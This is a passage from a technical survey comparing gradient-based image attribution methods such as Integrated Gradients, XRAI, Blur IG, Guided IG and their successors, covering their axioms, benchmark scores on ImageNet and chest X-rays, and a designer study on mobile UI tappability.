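The reply is only partly convincing, because a single network often contains sums. For example, one can explain why a network scores "cat" above "dog" by explaining the difference between the two scores. With IG, that explanation is the "cat" map minus the "dog" map. Guided IG uses a separate path for each score and for their difference, so subtracting the maps can give a different result from explaining the difference directly. The same applies to a group of networks whose scores are averaged.

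Linearity also prevents terms that don't involve a pixel from affecting its attribution. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that, for a method with linearity and dummy, a pixel's attribution depends only on the score's derivative with respect to that pixel. Adding $2\varepsilon x_2$ to the $F$ in the table leaves the derivative with respect to $x_1$ unchanged, but $x_1$ now has the smaller gradient at the start, so Guided IG moves it first and its attribution drops from $1 + \varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. This matters even to someone explaining only one network, because a barely relevant term elsewhere in the score can determine whether a pixel shows up on the map.

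Anchors reduce the problem a great deal. With $K$ anchors, the path for $F$ becomes a staircase close to the diagonal, and $x_1$ gets

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2(K+1)} + \varepsilon$$

For the suggested default of 20 anchors, this is about $0.524 + \varepsilon$, so the deviation from linearity shrinks from 0.5 to 0.024. This reduction may be a better argument for anchors than either of the two in the Guided IG paper.

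### XRAI's pixel scores and its ranking

XRAI computes ordinary IG attributions from a black and a white baseline and averages them. Lundstrom and colleagues extended the axioms to averages over baselines and found that IG still satisfies them. Completeness then means the attributions sum to the photograph's score minus the baselines' average score.

XRAI ranks segments rather than dividing the change in the class score among them. Segments overlap and their scores are averages, so the scores need not sum to that change. While the mask is empty, a segment's score satisfies linearity because it is an average of pixel attributions. After that, the score also depends on which overlapping segments were added earlier. These can differ between models, so linearity can fail.

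XRAI violates the dummy axiom by design. IG assigns zero to a pixel that doesn't affect the network's output, but XRAI still adds that pixel to the mask with the rest of its segment. XRAI also violates symmetry, because two interchangeable pixels can lie in different segments. It keeps implementation invariance, because the segments come from the photograph and the attributions from the gradients. It would lose this property if the segments came from the network's internal activations, as Boubekki and colleagues proposed, because two networks with identical outputs can have different activations.

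An axiomatic argument for IG supports only the pixel map that XRAI starts from. This doesn't make XRAI's ranking of regions wrong, but tests are needed to show whether it can be trusted.

### The axioms side by side

| Axiom | IG | XRAI, pixel scores | XRAI, ranking | Blur IG | Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | yes | yes, against the average baseline score | does not apply | yes, against the most blurred image | yes |
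| Linearity | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Dummy | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Implementation invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Non-decreasing positivity | yes | yes | does not apply | no | yes |
| Affine scale invariance, one pixel at a time | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Guided IG satisfies non-decreasing positivity because each pixel's value only moves from the baseline toward the input, never back. It fails affine scale invariance because changing a pixel's units changes the size of its gradient, which the method uses to decide the order in which pixels change.

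Satisfying more axioms doesn't necessarily make a map more useful. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions can show how the score would respond to a small change in one feature. It proves that if a method satisfies completeness and linearity, no rule for answering this from its attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing across all reasonably flexible models. For example, suppose two models depend only on the same pixel, and both score 0.2 at the baseline and 0.7 at the photograph. The pixel's attribution is 0.5 in both, even if a slight increase from its value in the photograph would raise one model's score and lower the other's.

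IG, XRAI's pixel scores, Blur IG and Guided IG all meet the premises of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. Guided IG meets them because the theorem requires linearity only for models without interactions between features, and on those models every path gives the same attributions. XRAI's ranking is neither complete nor linear, but the theorem still applies because it covers every way of interpreting IG's pixel scores, and the ranking is one of them.

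The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often trained networks mislead people. In Bilodeau and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, IG did about as well as random guessing, and so did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. Those tests changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, so they addressed a much narrower question than whether a network relied on a bird's head. For questions about a particular change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the network many times.

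## Tests and uses by other researchers, 2021 to 2026

Most published scores for XRAI, Blur IG and Guided IG come from their own developers or from developers of rival methods. XRAI has had one detailed independent test, on chest X-rays, and one study of how professional designers read its maps. There appears to be little independent evidence on Blur IG and Guided IG. Recent benchmarks that use planted evidence or newer kinds of network include plain IG but not Blur IG or Guided IG.

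### Finding disease on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods, including XRAI, IG and Grad-CAM, in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published the study in October 2021, with "(Un)Trustworthiness" in the title changed to "Trustworthiness". Most of the team worked at Massachusetts General Hospital, and Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 randomisation tests, was a co-author.

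The team trained one set of networks to recognise pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung, and another to recognise pneumonia. The pneumothorax test set had 1,068 X-rays, including 246 cases with exact outlines of the affected area. The pneumonia test set had 1,486 X-rays, including 601 cases with the affected area marked by rectangles. The team checked whether each method's maps covered the disease, changed when the network's weights were randomised, and stayed similar for a second network trained to do the same job.

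For localisation, they compared every method with two references. One was the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images, which gives the same map for every patient. The other was a network trained directly on the marked areas, U-Net for pneumothorax and RetinaNet for pneumonia. These are the localisation AUC scores:

| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to find the disease | 0.874 | 0.947 |
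| XRAI | 0.800 | 0.890 |
| Average of marked areas | 0.730 | 0.886 |
| Plain gradient | 0.697 | 0.787 |
| IG | 0.669 | 0.787 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.651 | 0.809 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.640 | 0.608 |

XRAI scored highest of the eight methods on both diseases and was the only one to beat the average map, though by only 0.004 on pneumonia. The average map probably does so well because lungs are in nearly the same place on every chest X-ray.

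Arun and colleagues relied mainly on a stricter measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision and recall, the two shares that the F1 score combines, give no credit for leaving healthy tissue blank, which is easy when the diseased area is small. On this measure XRAI scored 0.224 for pneumothorax, against 0.142 for the average map and 0.404 for U-Net. For pneumonia the three scores were 0.519, 0.465 and 0.596. XRAI's differences from the average map and from the trained networks were statistically significant. Its pneumothorax score varied between X-rays with a standard deviation of 0.240, which is larger than the score itself. Because the score cannot be negative, it must have been close to zero on many images.

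### Why the rankings differ from those in the original papers

XRAI also beat IG on photographs in its designers' tests, but it scored slightly below IG on retinas. A likely reason is the size of the diseased area. Pneumonia can fill much of a lung, while the signs of retinal disease are often tiny spots, and XRAI excludes segments under 20 pixels. The chest X-ray result goes against Google Cloud's advice to use plain IG for X-rays, at least for locating disease.

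Grad-CAM nearly tied with XRAI on the 2019 information curves, but its AUC for pneumothorax was below IG's. In the networks that Arun and colleagues used, Grad-CAM's map starts as a 10 by 10 grid. They point out that enlarging such a coarse map spreads attribution outside an exact outline, which lowers the score less when the region is marked with a rectangle. Grad-CAM accordingly came second among the eight methods on pneumonia, which was marked with rectangles.

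In the Guided IG paper, SmoothGrad raised IG's score on photographs but lowered it on retinal images. It also lowered the score on both sets of chest X-rays. A method's rank on ImageNet therefore does not reliably predict its rank on medical images.

As with photographs, high overlap doesn't show that a map explains the network. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A network may use the tube as a clue, but much of the tube can lie outside the marked area. They recommend a detection or segmentation network if the goal is to find the disease, though such a network doesn't explain what the original classifier relied on.

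*Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a 2024 study of tuberculosis screening for immigrants and refugees bound for the United States, displays XRAI and Grad-CAM maps side by side for ten X-rays, five that the network correctly classified as abnormal and five false positives. The two methods mostly highlighted similar regions, with some differences in extent and severity. Agreement on ten images is weak support for either method's maps, because both methods favour compact regions.

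### XRAI after randomising the weights

XRAI's designers argued in 2019 that XRAI must depend on the model because IG does, but they didn't show XRAI maps for a randomised network. Arun and colleagues tested this by randomising an InceptionV3 network from the output downwards, as in the 2018 tests. They compared the maps from before and after randomisation using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images.

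To decide how much a map should change, they took 50 random pairs of each method's maps, produced by the trained network for different X-rays, and averaged their similarity. A method passed if randomising the network changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would.

| Method | Pneumothorax, random weights | Pneumothorax, other patient | Pneumonia, random weights | Pneumonia, other patient |
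|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |
| IG | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| Plain gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |

XRAI and IG were the only two of the eight methods to fail on both diseases. Small margins decided some of the other results. On pneumothorax, the plain gradient failed by 0.011 and guided backpropagation passed by 0.004, the reverse of their 2018 results. XRAI failed much more clearly, at 0.183 on pneumothorax and 0.077 on pneumonia.

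Part of the failure may come from IG. Sarpong and Commey describe XRAI as an aggregation layer over IG that makes the maps more readable without changing the underlying attributions, so XRAI would inherit any insensitivity in those attributions. But XRAI failed by a wider margin than IG did. Its segmentation, which Xu and colleagues had called "oblivious to the model", is a likely cause, because the segments vary between patients but are the same for a trained network and a random one.

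Despite the failure, XRAI's ranking must depend on the weights, because maps from the trained network covered the disease significantly better than maps from the random one on both datasets. Training must have improved the order of the regions, even though the maps still looked alike overall. A better control would compare each XRAI map with one made from random attributions on the same X-ray. The two maps would have the same region borders, so any difference would come from the ranking.

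### Repeatability

XRAI produced the most repeatable maps of the eight methods. Arun and colleagues trained two InceptionV3 networks for each disease and compared the maps from the two networks for the same X-rays. XRAI's similarity was 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. The pneumonia score was higher than the 0.802 between two separately trained RetinaNets. XRAI also scored highest when the second network was a DenseNet121, which has a different design, with 0.487 for pneumothorax and 0.754 for pneumonia.

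They required a similarity of at least 0.5, the midpoint of the scale. XRAI meets this threshold too easily because its maps consist of large patches and resemble one another even for different patients. On pneumothorax, maps from two trained networks for the same X-ray (0.643) were barely more alike than maps from one network for two different patients (0.631). On pneumonia the gap was much wider (0.836 against 0.646), so the agreement between the two networks' maps was specific to the patient.

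In the pneumothorax test, training a second network also unexpectedly changed XRAI's maps more (similarity 0.643) than randomising the first network did (0.814). Shared borders can't explain this, because the borders are the same in both comparisons. Whatever the cause, high repeatability is not evidence for XRAI when a random network's map is at least as similar to the original.

Repeatability is also not always desirable. Two networks can reach the same accuracy by using different clues, and accurate maps would then differ.

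### Planting the evidence

Researchers can test whether a map highlights the right pixels by training a network to use a clue they have chosen. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* with backdoors, a technique borrowed from attacks on neural networks. They added a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some of the training images and changed their labels to one target class. The trained network then assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class, so a good map for the class should highlight the trigger.

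The benchmark scores a map in several ways. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger that the top-ranked pixels cover. If the trigger has 500 pixels and 300 of them are among the 500 top-ranked ones, the recall is 0.6. Another test replaces the top-ranked pixels with those of the clean photograph and checks whether the network stops predicting the target class. A combined score also requires the network's confidence in the true class to recover, because replacing pixels could lower the target score by disrupting the network even if the map missed the trigger.

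Restoring real pixels avoids much of the trouble with black or blurred patches, since the repaired image lies between two images that the network can handle. But the test is narrower than explaining ordinary photographs, because the trigger is a single, very strong clue, and a method that finds it might still miss a combination of weak ones.

The benchmark covers nine methods, including IG, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, but not XRAI, Blur IG or Guided IG. It would be especially demanding for XRAI because some of the triggers are invisible and differ from image to image, so a segmenter that relies on colour differences would have no border to follow. Blur IG would have difficulty with triggers made of fine detail, which disappear early in the blurring, so the map should show their attribution only near the sharp end of the path.

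### Vision transformers

The original tests all used convolutional networks. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all the patches of an image. XRAI, Blur IG and Guided IG need only the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, so they can run on transformers without changes. For video networks, *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* lists XRAI and Blur IG among the methods that do not change the gradient rules, work with any network design and produce maps at the full resolution of the input. However, the ability to run a method on a new network is little evidence that its maps are good.

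Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. They tested IG and SmoothGrad, but none of the three refinements. Seven of the networks were transformer variants and only one was convolutional.

Some of their findings probably matter for the three methods anyway. Gradient-based methods got worse on Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows. Nishankar and colleagues explain that the windows restrict how gradients pass between patches, and that this can leave artefacts along the window borders. XRAI might average out these artefacts if its segments are larger than the windows. Guided IG is more exposed because it uses the gradients both to choose which pixels to move and to compute their attributions, so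 an artefact could affect both the path and the map.

The benchmark gives another reason to distrust localisation scores based on rectangles. Grad-CAM and a variant of it did best on the standard pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a map falls inside a rectangle around the object. If the rectangle fills 60% of the photograph, a random point falls inside it 60% of the time. When Nishankar and colleagues instead used exact outlines and the spread of the whole map, they found that much of the apparent lead came from the test being too easy. The 2020 ImageNet scores for XRAI and Blur IG also relied on rectangles, although AUC uses every pixel and so depends less on a single lucky point.

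Attention rollout, which traces attention through the layers of a transformer, gave consistently stable maps but located objects poorly. Stable maps can be inaccurate, so XRAI's repeatability on X-rays does not show that its maps there are accurate.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) tests whether larger networks give better maps, using nine convolutional networks of the ResNet and DenseNet families and two vision transformers. The five attribution methods tested include IG and Grad-CAM but not XRAI, Blur IG or Guided IG. One of the paper's measures rates a map higher for positive attribution on the object and negative attribution outside it. That measure would suit XRAI's signed sums in the photograph of a cat and a dog, where the dog counts against "cat". But it would penalise an accurate map if part of the cat actually lowered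 the score for "cat".

### Explaining which buttons look tappable

In *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis*, Schoop, Chen and colleagues (2022) used XRAI to help phone app designers. Users often can't tell whether an icon or piece of text will respond to a tap. The team had five people rate each of 18,667 elements from 3,218 Android screens, and trained a network to predict whether an element looks tappable. The network receives the whole screenshot and a mask marking the element. On held-out elements, it had a precision of 91.5% and a recall of 80.2%.

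They changed only how XRAI divides the screenshot, using the rectangles that the app defines for its buttons, images and text fields instead of colour. Each region on the map was then something a designer could move or restyle. This works less well where one rectangle covers a lot of the screen. On a login screen, an image and the form around it had much the same attribution, possibly because the app defines them as a single element.

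In the examples that Schoop and colleagues analysed, XRAI usually gave the most attribution to the selected element. For a "Dismiss" button that the network rated 99% likely to look tappable, the rest of the screen hardly mattered. They suggest that the network had learned to recognise a standard button style. Some of the attribution may instead belong to the mask, if the path from the baseline changes the mask along with the picture. A few pieces of text also had extremely high attributions, which they call anomalies.

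The team then showed the system to 14 professional designers at a large technology company and analysed the responses of the 13 who gave written feedback. Each designer saw one practice example and five others. Each example had a screenshot with a marked element, the predicted probability, the XRAI heatmap, a copy of the screenshot darkened where attribution was low, and ten similar elements from other apps. The network had classified half of the similar elements as tappable.

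Eleven designers thought the predictions were accurate, and at least five praised the similar examples. The heatmap was less popular. Two designers called it useful, while four found it confusing or wanted better instructions. One wrote that it "definitely needs some mental shift to understand", and another said that it didn't match how they would judge a screen. Some wanted to know why an element mattered or what to change, which a heatmap doesn't show.

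Schoop and colleagues warn that a highlighted region is not necessarily tappable itself. The map shows which parts of the screen influence the prediction for the selected element, so a text label may be bright because it makes a nearby button look tappable. They add that removing such text would probably change the prediction for the button. This is a causal claim, although they caution elsewhere that saliency maps can't establish causes. A designer could test it by deleting the text and running the network again.

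They also warn against comparing XRAI values between screens, partly because XRAI averages attribution over a region's area. Suppose a text label contributes 0.2 to the score on each of two screens, but covers 1,000 pixels on one and 10,000 on the other. Its XRAI value is 0.0002 on the first screen and 0.00002 on the second. The order of regions within one screen is more meaningful than the raw numbers.

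This study is not fully independent, since four of its six authors worked at Google Research and the lead author did the work as an intern there. It also had no comparison group with a different kind of heatmap, so the designers' confusion may apply to saliency maps in general, not just to XRAI. The study didn't test whether the maps were faithful to the network.

### Where to get the software

PAIR's Saliency Library, a free Python package, includes XRAI, Blur IG and code for the information curves that the original papers used as a test. PAIR notes that the library is not an official Google product. The commercial version of XRAI is part of Vertex Explainable AI, which Google Cloud deprecated on March 16, 2026. Google Cloud is adding no new features to the service and will shut it down on March 16, 2027. It suggests switching to open-source libraries for LIME and SHAP, a family of methods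 based on the Shapley value.

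## Path methods built on Blur IG and Guided IG, 2023 to 2026

Blur IG and Guided IG are both designed to reduce grain by changing the route from baseline to photograph. In 2023, Yang and colleagues proposed Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), which keeps the route but changes how credit is divided at each step. It can be applied on top of IG, Blur IG or Guided IG. Other researchers have since proposed new routes, which they usually test against Blur IG and Guided IG. Most of the recent scores for the two methods come from these comparisons.

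### IDGI and the sideways part of a step

Kapishnikov and colleagues had traced part of IG's noise to gradients that point away from the path. Guided IG chooses a path that avoids these gradients, while IDGI removes their effect at each step.

Suppose the gradient for two pixels is (3, 1) and the path moves both pixels by 0.1. The usual rule multiplies the gradient by the movement, which gives the pixels 0.3 and 0.1. The movement has a part along the gradient, (0.12, 0.04), and a part at right angles to it, (−0.02, 0.06). The second part leaves the score unchanged, but multiplying it by the gradient gives (−0.06, 0.06), which shifts credit from the first pixel to the second. Yang and colleagues call this shift "noise". Removing it gives attributions of 0.36 and 0.04.

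In general, IDGI gives pixel $i$ the following credit for a step:

$$\frac{g_i^2\,d}{g\cdot g}$$

Here $g_i$ is the pixel's gradient, $d$ is the change in the score over the step, and $g\cdot g$ is the sum of the squared gradients of all the pixels.

The pixel's own movement does not appear in this formula. If only the second pixel had moved by 0.1, the score would have risen by 0.1, and IDGI would have given 0.09 of that to the first pixel, which stayed still. This has a benefit, since a black pixel can now get credit even with a black baseline. But consider a linear model with weights $w_i$. Its gradients never change, so the steps add up to

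$$\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}\,\big(F(x) - F(x')\big)$$

For a linear model, the photograph affects the IDGI map only through its total score, so two different photographs with the same score would get the same map. Deep networks are not linear, and their IDGI maps do differ between photographs. Still, the formula measures how sensitive the network is to each pixel along the path and ignores how much the pixel differs from the baseline.

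Squaring also removes the signs, so no pixel can get negative attribution on a step where the score rises. In the XRAI paper's photograph of a cat and a dog, for example, the dog ranks last for "cat" because its attribution is negative. With squaring, the dog could not get a negative attribution if the "cat" score rose along the whole path.

Yang and colleagues tested IDGI on 11 ImageNet classifiers, with 33,000 to 39,000 correctly classified photographs for each. These are the scores for InceptionV3:

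| Method | Insertion | SIC | Localisation AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.348 | 0.087 | 0.679 |
| IG with IDGI | 0.478 | 0.294 | 0.811 |
| Blur IG | 0.305 | 0.171 | 0.696 |
| Blur IG with IDGI | 0.446 | 0.232 | 0.790 |
| Guided IG | 0.368 | 0.061 | 0.664 |
| Guided IG with IDGI | 0.460 | 0.286 | 0.799 |

IDGI raised all three scores for all three methods on every classifier. With IDGI added, standard IG's straight-line path scored better than the Blur IG and Guided IG paths on all three measures for all 11 classifiers.

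Without IDGI, the order of Blur IG and Guided IG depends on the test. Guided IG scored higher on insertion for all 11 classifiers. On SIC, Blur IG scored higher for all 11 when the horizontal axis was file size, but Guided IG scored higher for all 11 when it was MS-SSIM. Both versions of SIC began with a blurred image, like Blur IG's path, while insertion began with a black one, like Guided IG's, so the starting image alone does not explain the order.

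### A replication on ten classifiers

Singhi and Kumari repeated the comparison on ten of these architectures, using PyTorch networks and 128 steps. IDGI improved most of the scores, but not all. With IDGI, Blur IG's SIC fell from 0.362 to 0.348 on MobileNetV2, from 0.425 to 0.408 on ResNet50V2 and from 0.588 to 0.570 on ResNet101V2. IG's fell from 0.260 to 0.240 on ResNet152V2. (The paper's conclusion can be read as saying that the improvement held mostly for MobileNetV2 and the ResNets, but in its tables those are the networks with the exceptions.)

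Singhi and Kumari suggest that residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, may interfere with IDGI. I'd first look at the scores without IDGI, which are strange.

Blur IG's SIC score was 0.005 on VGG16 but 0.336 on VGG19, although the two networks are nearly identical and neither has residual connections. Yang and colleagues had found 0.082 and 0.098. Each exception also had an unusually high score without IDGI. An inconsistency in the code or the networks therefore seems at least as likely a cause as residual connections.

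The replication also showed that IDGI needs more steps than the methods it is applied to. On InceptionV3, going from 8 to 128 steps raised the SIC of IG with IDGI by 0.473, to 0.527, but raised that of plain IG by only 0.004. IDGI divides up the whole change in score over each step using the gradient at the start of the step, which soon becomes inaccurate on a long step. The completeness check doesn't reveal this problem, because IDGI's attributions add up to the right total by construction, even with a single step.

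Singhi and Kumari noticed that Blur IG's images hardly changed until about the last 10% of the steps, so most of the gradients were computed on images where the score was low and nearly constant. They used this to explain why Blur IG gained less from extra steps than IG when both were combined with IDGI. The finding also suggests that badly spaced steps may worsen Blur IG's results in comparisons like this one.

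Guided IG's maps looked starkly different depending on whether the program ran on a graphics processor or a CPU. Singhi and Kumari followed up by comparing maps for each photograph before and after JPEG compression, and Guided IG's maps changed the most of the six versions tested. This fits the earlier example in which a difference of less than one grey level decided which of two pixels got the credit. All three methods were much more stable with IDGI, though the test used squared error, which favours maps with small values.

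### Softer weights

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, replaced IDGI's weights with a formula that has an adjustable setting. Their method, ERIG, gives pixel $i$ this share of each change in score:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

A small $\tau$ concentrates the credit on the pixels with the largest gradients, and a large one spreads it evenly. For the gradient (3, 1), IDGI gives the two pixels shares of 0.9 and 0.1. ERIG gives them about 0.93 and 0.07 with $\tau = 3$, the value that Myana and colleagues found effective on several networks. Myana and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much a small change to the photograph can alter the map through the weights, and this limit shrinks as $\tau$ grows.

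The exponential of zero is one, so ERIG gives a positive share even to a pixel that the network ignores completely. It therefore breaks the dummy axiom, which IDGI keeps. If the squared gradients are small compared with $\tau$, the shares are almost equal, and the map is a nearly uniform grey with a faint pattern. Such a map would barely change between a photograph and a slightly altered copy, which could account for some of the reported gain in stability, an average of about 47 times over the next-best method. On tests that use only the ranking of the pixels, where a uniform background makes no difference, ERIG's average lead is 0.44%.

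### IG² follows gradients away from the photograph

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, changed both the path and the baseline. They build the path backwards, starting from the photograph:

1. Choose a reference photograph from another class.
2. Compare the network's activations for the two photographs in its second-to-last layer.
3. Change the original photograph by a small step in the direction that brings its activations closer to the reference's.
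4. Repeat. The last image becomes the baseline, and the images along the way, in reverse order, become the path.

They then integrate the gradients of the class score along this path as usual, and average the results over several references.

IG² is closely related to IDGI. If each step of IG² followed the gradient of the class score, a pixel would move in proportion to $g_i$. Multiplying that movement by $g_i$ would give an attribution proportional to $g_i^2$, which is IDGI's rule. IG² instead follows the gradient of a distance between activations, so the match is approximate. IG² is also a real path method, whereas IDGI drops part of every step and so no longer follows a connected path.

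Zhuo and Ge argue that Guided IG is too constrained. Each pixel must stay between its baseline and final values, so the path takes longer to leave the region where the score is flat, and a black baseline still leaves dark objects without credit. They also criticize Blur IG because its blurred baseline depends only on the photograph and contains no information about what the network would accept as another class.

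Zhuo and Ge acknowledge that they find IG²'s baseline with the same kind of optimisation that attackers use to fool classifiers, but without the usual limit on how far the image may change. They maintain that the result stays close to realistic images. Matching a reference's activations does not guarantee this, because a pattern that means nothing to a person can also produce the same activations.

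On ImageNet with Inception-v3, IG² had a localisation AUC of 0.805, against 0.599 for Guided IG and 0.536 for IG. On a test that restores the top-ranked pixels first, the three methods scored 0.656, 0.545 and 0.476 respectively. On the deletion test, where lower is better, IG² scored 0.115 and Guided IG 0.212. Expected IG, which uses straight paths from real photographs of other classes, scored 0.116, so an informative baseline was enough to nearly match IG², at least on that test. Zhuo and Ge did not test Blur IG.

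An experiment on maps of defects on silicon wafers also separated the effects of path and baseline. Using IG²'s baseline with a straight-line path raised the AUC from 0.732 to 0.845, close to the full method's 0.849. The path mattered more when pixels were restored. IG²'s baseline raised that score from 0.829 to 0.842, and adding its path raised it to 0.898. Guided IG's path from the same baseline scored 0.781 and 0.819 on the two measures, lower than the straight line on both.

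The choice of reference can matter too. For photographs that contained other objects, references from closely related classes gave an AUC of 0.905, compared with 0.864 for unrelated ones. For objects on plain backgrounds, unrelated references did better, with an AUC of 0.781 compared with 0.755 for related ones.

### Manifold IG stays among images a generator can draw

The midpoint of a straight line between two photographs of faces is a double exposure that looks like neither face. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) wanted every image on the path to look like a plausible photograph. They used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress images into short lists of numbers and reconstruct the images from them.

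Their path runs through the space of compressed lists. Let $D(z)$ be the image that the second network draws from the list $z$. The method looks for intermediate lists $z_1, z_2, \dots$ between two fixed ends that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_t \big\|D(z_{t+1}) - D(z_t)\big\|^2$$

The resulting path approximates a geodesic, the shortest path along the curved surface of images the generator can produce. Integrating the classifier's gradients along this path gives the attributions.

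Zaher and colleagues object that Guided IG's path strays far from the straight line and may enter regions full of adversarial examples. The poor retinal scores of unanchored Guided IG are consistent with this. They also say that Blur IG can lose fine detail because of the blurring. This objection is less convincing, because Blur IG's path ends at the sharp photograph, so the attribution includes all of any rise in the score as the detail returns. For the Maltese dog in the Blur IG paper, most of the attribution came from the part of the path where detail returns.

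Manifold IG is also meant to resist attacks on explanations. An attacker can change a photograph imperceptibly so that the prediction stays the same but the map resembles that of another image. Zaher and colleagues report that their path makes this substantially harder.

The method's drawback is that it explains only images the generator can produce. Zaher and colleagues passed whole datasets through the autoencoder and trained their classifiers on the reconstructed images. Explaining an existing classifier's decision about an original photograph is harder, because the reconstruction may lack whatever the classifier relied on.

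Part of the motivation is that maps look better when they follow the natural variation in images. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) describes this idea and includes a user study on attributions for handwritten digits. People judged the part of an attribution that lay along the data surface more structured than the part at right angles to it. This is evidence about appearance, and a network can rely on features that look like noise to people.

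### Spectral IG adds the strongest patterns first

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps Blur IG's idea of adding coarse content before fine detail, but does so without blurring. The same team also criticised Guided IG's path for passing through unrealistic images.

Spectral IG subtracts the baseline from the photograph and applies singular value decomposition to the difference, one colour channel at a time. This expresses each channel's grid of differences as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one profile down the rows and one across the columns. Each pattern's strength is its singular value. The path fades in the strongest patterns first. With the default setting, the strongest pattern fades in over the first 40% of the path, a pattern half as strong between 30% and 70%, and the faintest patterns over the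 last 40%.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition sorts patterns by strength, and that strong patterns only tend to be coarse in natural images. For example, a window blind with hundreds of thin, regular stripes is a single pattern and would appear at the start, whereas Blur IG would restore it near the end.

A tiny image shows how the path behaves. Take a black baseline and an image of four pixels, three white (1) and one black (0):

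$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.17 & 0.72\\ 0.72 & 0.45\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-0.17 & 0.28\\ 0.28 & -0.45\end{pmatrix}$$

If the first pattern is added completely before the second, the black pixel brightens to 0.45 and then returns to 0. It can therefore get credit, whereas IG would give it none. But the top two pixels, which are equal in the baseline and in the image, follow different paths, one through 1.17 and the other through 0.72. Spectral IG therefore violates IG's symmetry axiom, although Kim and colleagues write that it preserves IG's full axiomatic guarantees. They prove a different symmetry, which concerns how the map changes when someone flips or rotates the whole image.

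They criticize Blur IG because its maps concentrate on the outlines of objects, and Guided IG because it needs a new gradient to choose each step. They also note that neither method's path has an optimality guarantee like theirs. Their guarantee is that, at each stage, the strongest patterns give the closest possible copy of the difference for that number of patterns. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee faithful attributions.

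Kim and colleagues compared ten methods on three datasets (ImageNet, pets and flowers), using three networks on each. Their main measure, DiffID, is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

| Method | ImageNet, ResNet18 | ImageNet, VGG16 | ImageNet, InceptionV3 | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 | 0.407 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 | 0.390 |
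| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 | 0.304 |
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.288 |
| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 | 0.279 |
| IG² | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.257 | 0.275 |

Blur IG came a close second on average. It beat Spectral IG on DiffID in two of the nine combinations and on deletion in six, so Spectral IG's lead comes mainly from insertion. Spectral IG also came first on ROAD for all three ImageNet networks, with Blur IG second each time.

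IG² and Manifold IG, both newer than Blur IG, scored slightly lower on average than plain IG. The test may have been unfair to them. Kim and colleagues ran only two rounds of optimisation for Manifold IG's path, which may have left the path close to its initial shape. IG² did especially badly on flowers, scoring 0.019 on ResNet18, and the IG² paper warns that the method's results depend on the choice of reference.

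A smaller test in the appendix is more revealing about Blur IG. On ResNet18 with 500 ImageNet photographs, Kim and colleagues varied the baseline:

| Method | Black | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

A straight-line path from a blurred copy of the image scores 0.304, close to Blur IG's 0.312 in the main test. Almost all of Blur IG's lead over ordinary IG on this network may therefore come from its starting image rather than its scale-space path. Guided IG also beats Spectral IG when both start from the average colour, but Spectral IG has the highest average over the three baselines and varies least, as Kim and colleagues emphasise.

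They also tried other ways of adding coarse content first. Paths built from cosine waves, wavelets and a pyramid of blurred images averaged 0.273, 0.335 and 0.351 over the nine combinations, all below Blur IG. Adding coarse content first is therefore not enough by itself to produce a high score.

Kim and colleagues describe three more new paths. One averages over random routes (2023), and another uses a diffusion model to keep the images realistic (2024). The third, their own Manifold-Aligned Guided IG (2026), combines Guided IG's pixel selection with a path that stays near realistic images.

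### Blur IG and Guided IG as the methods to beat

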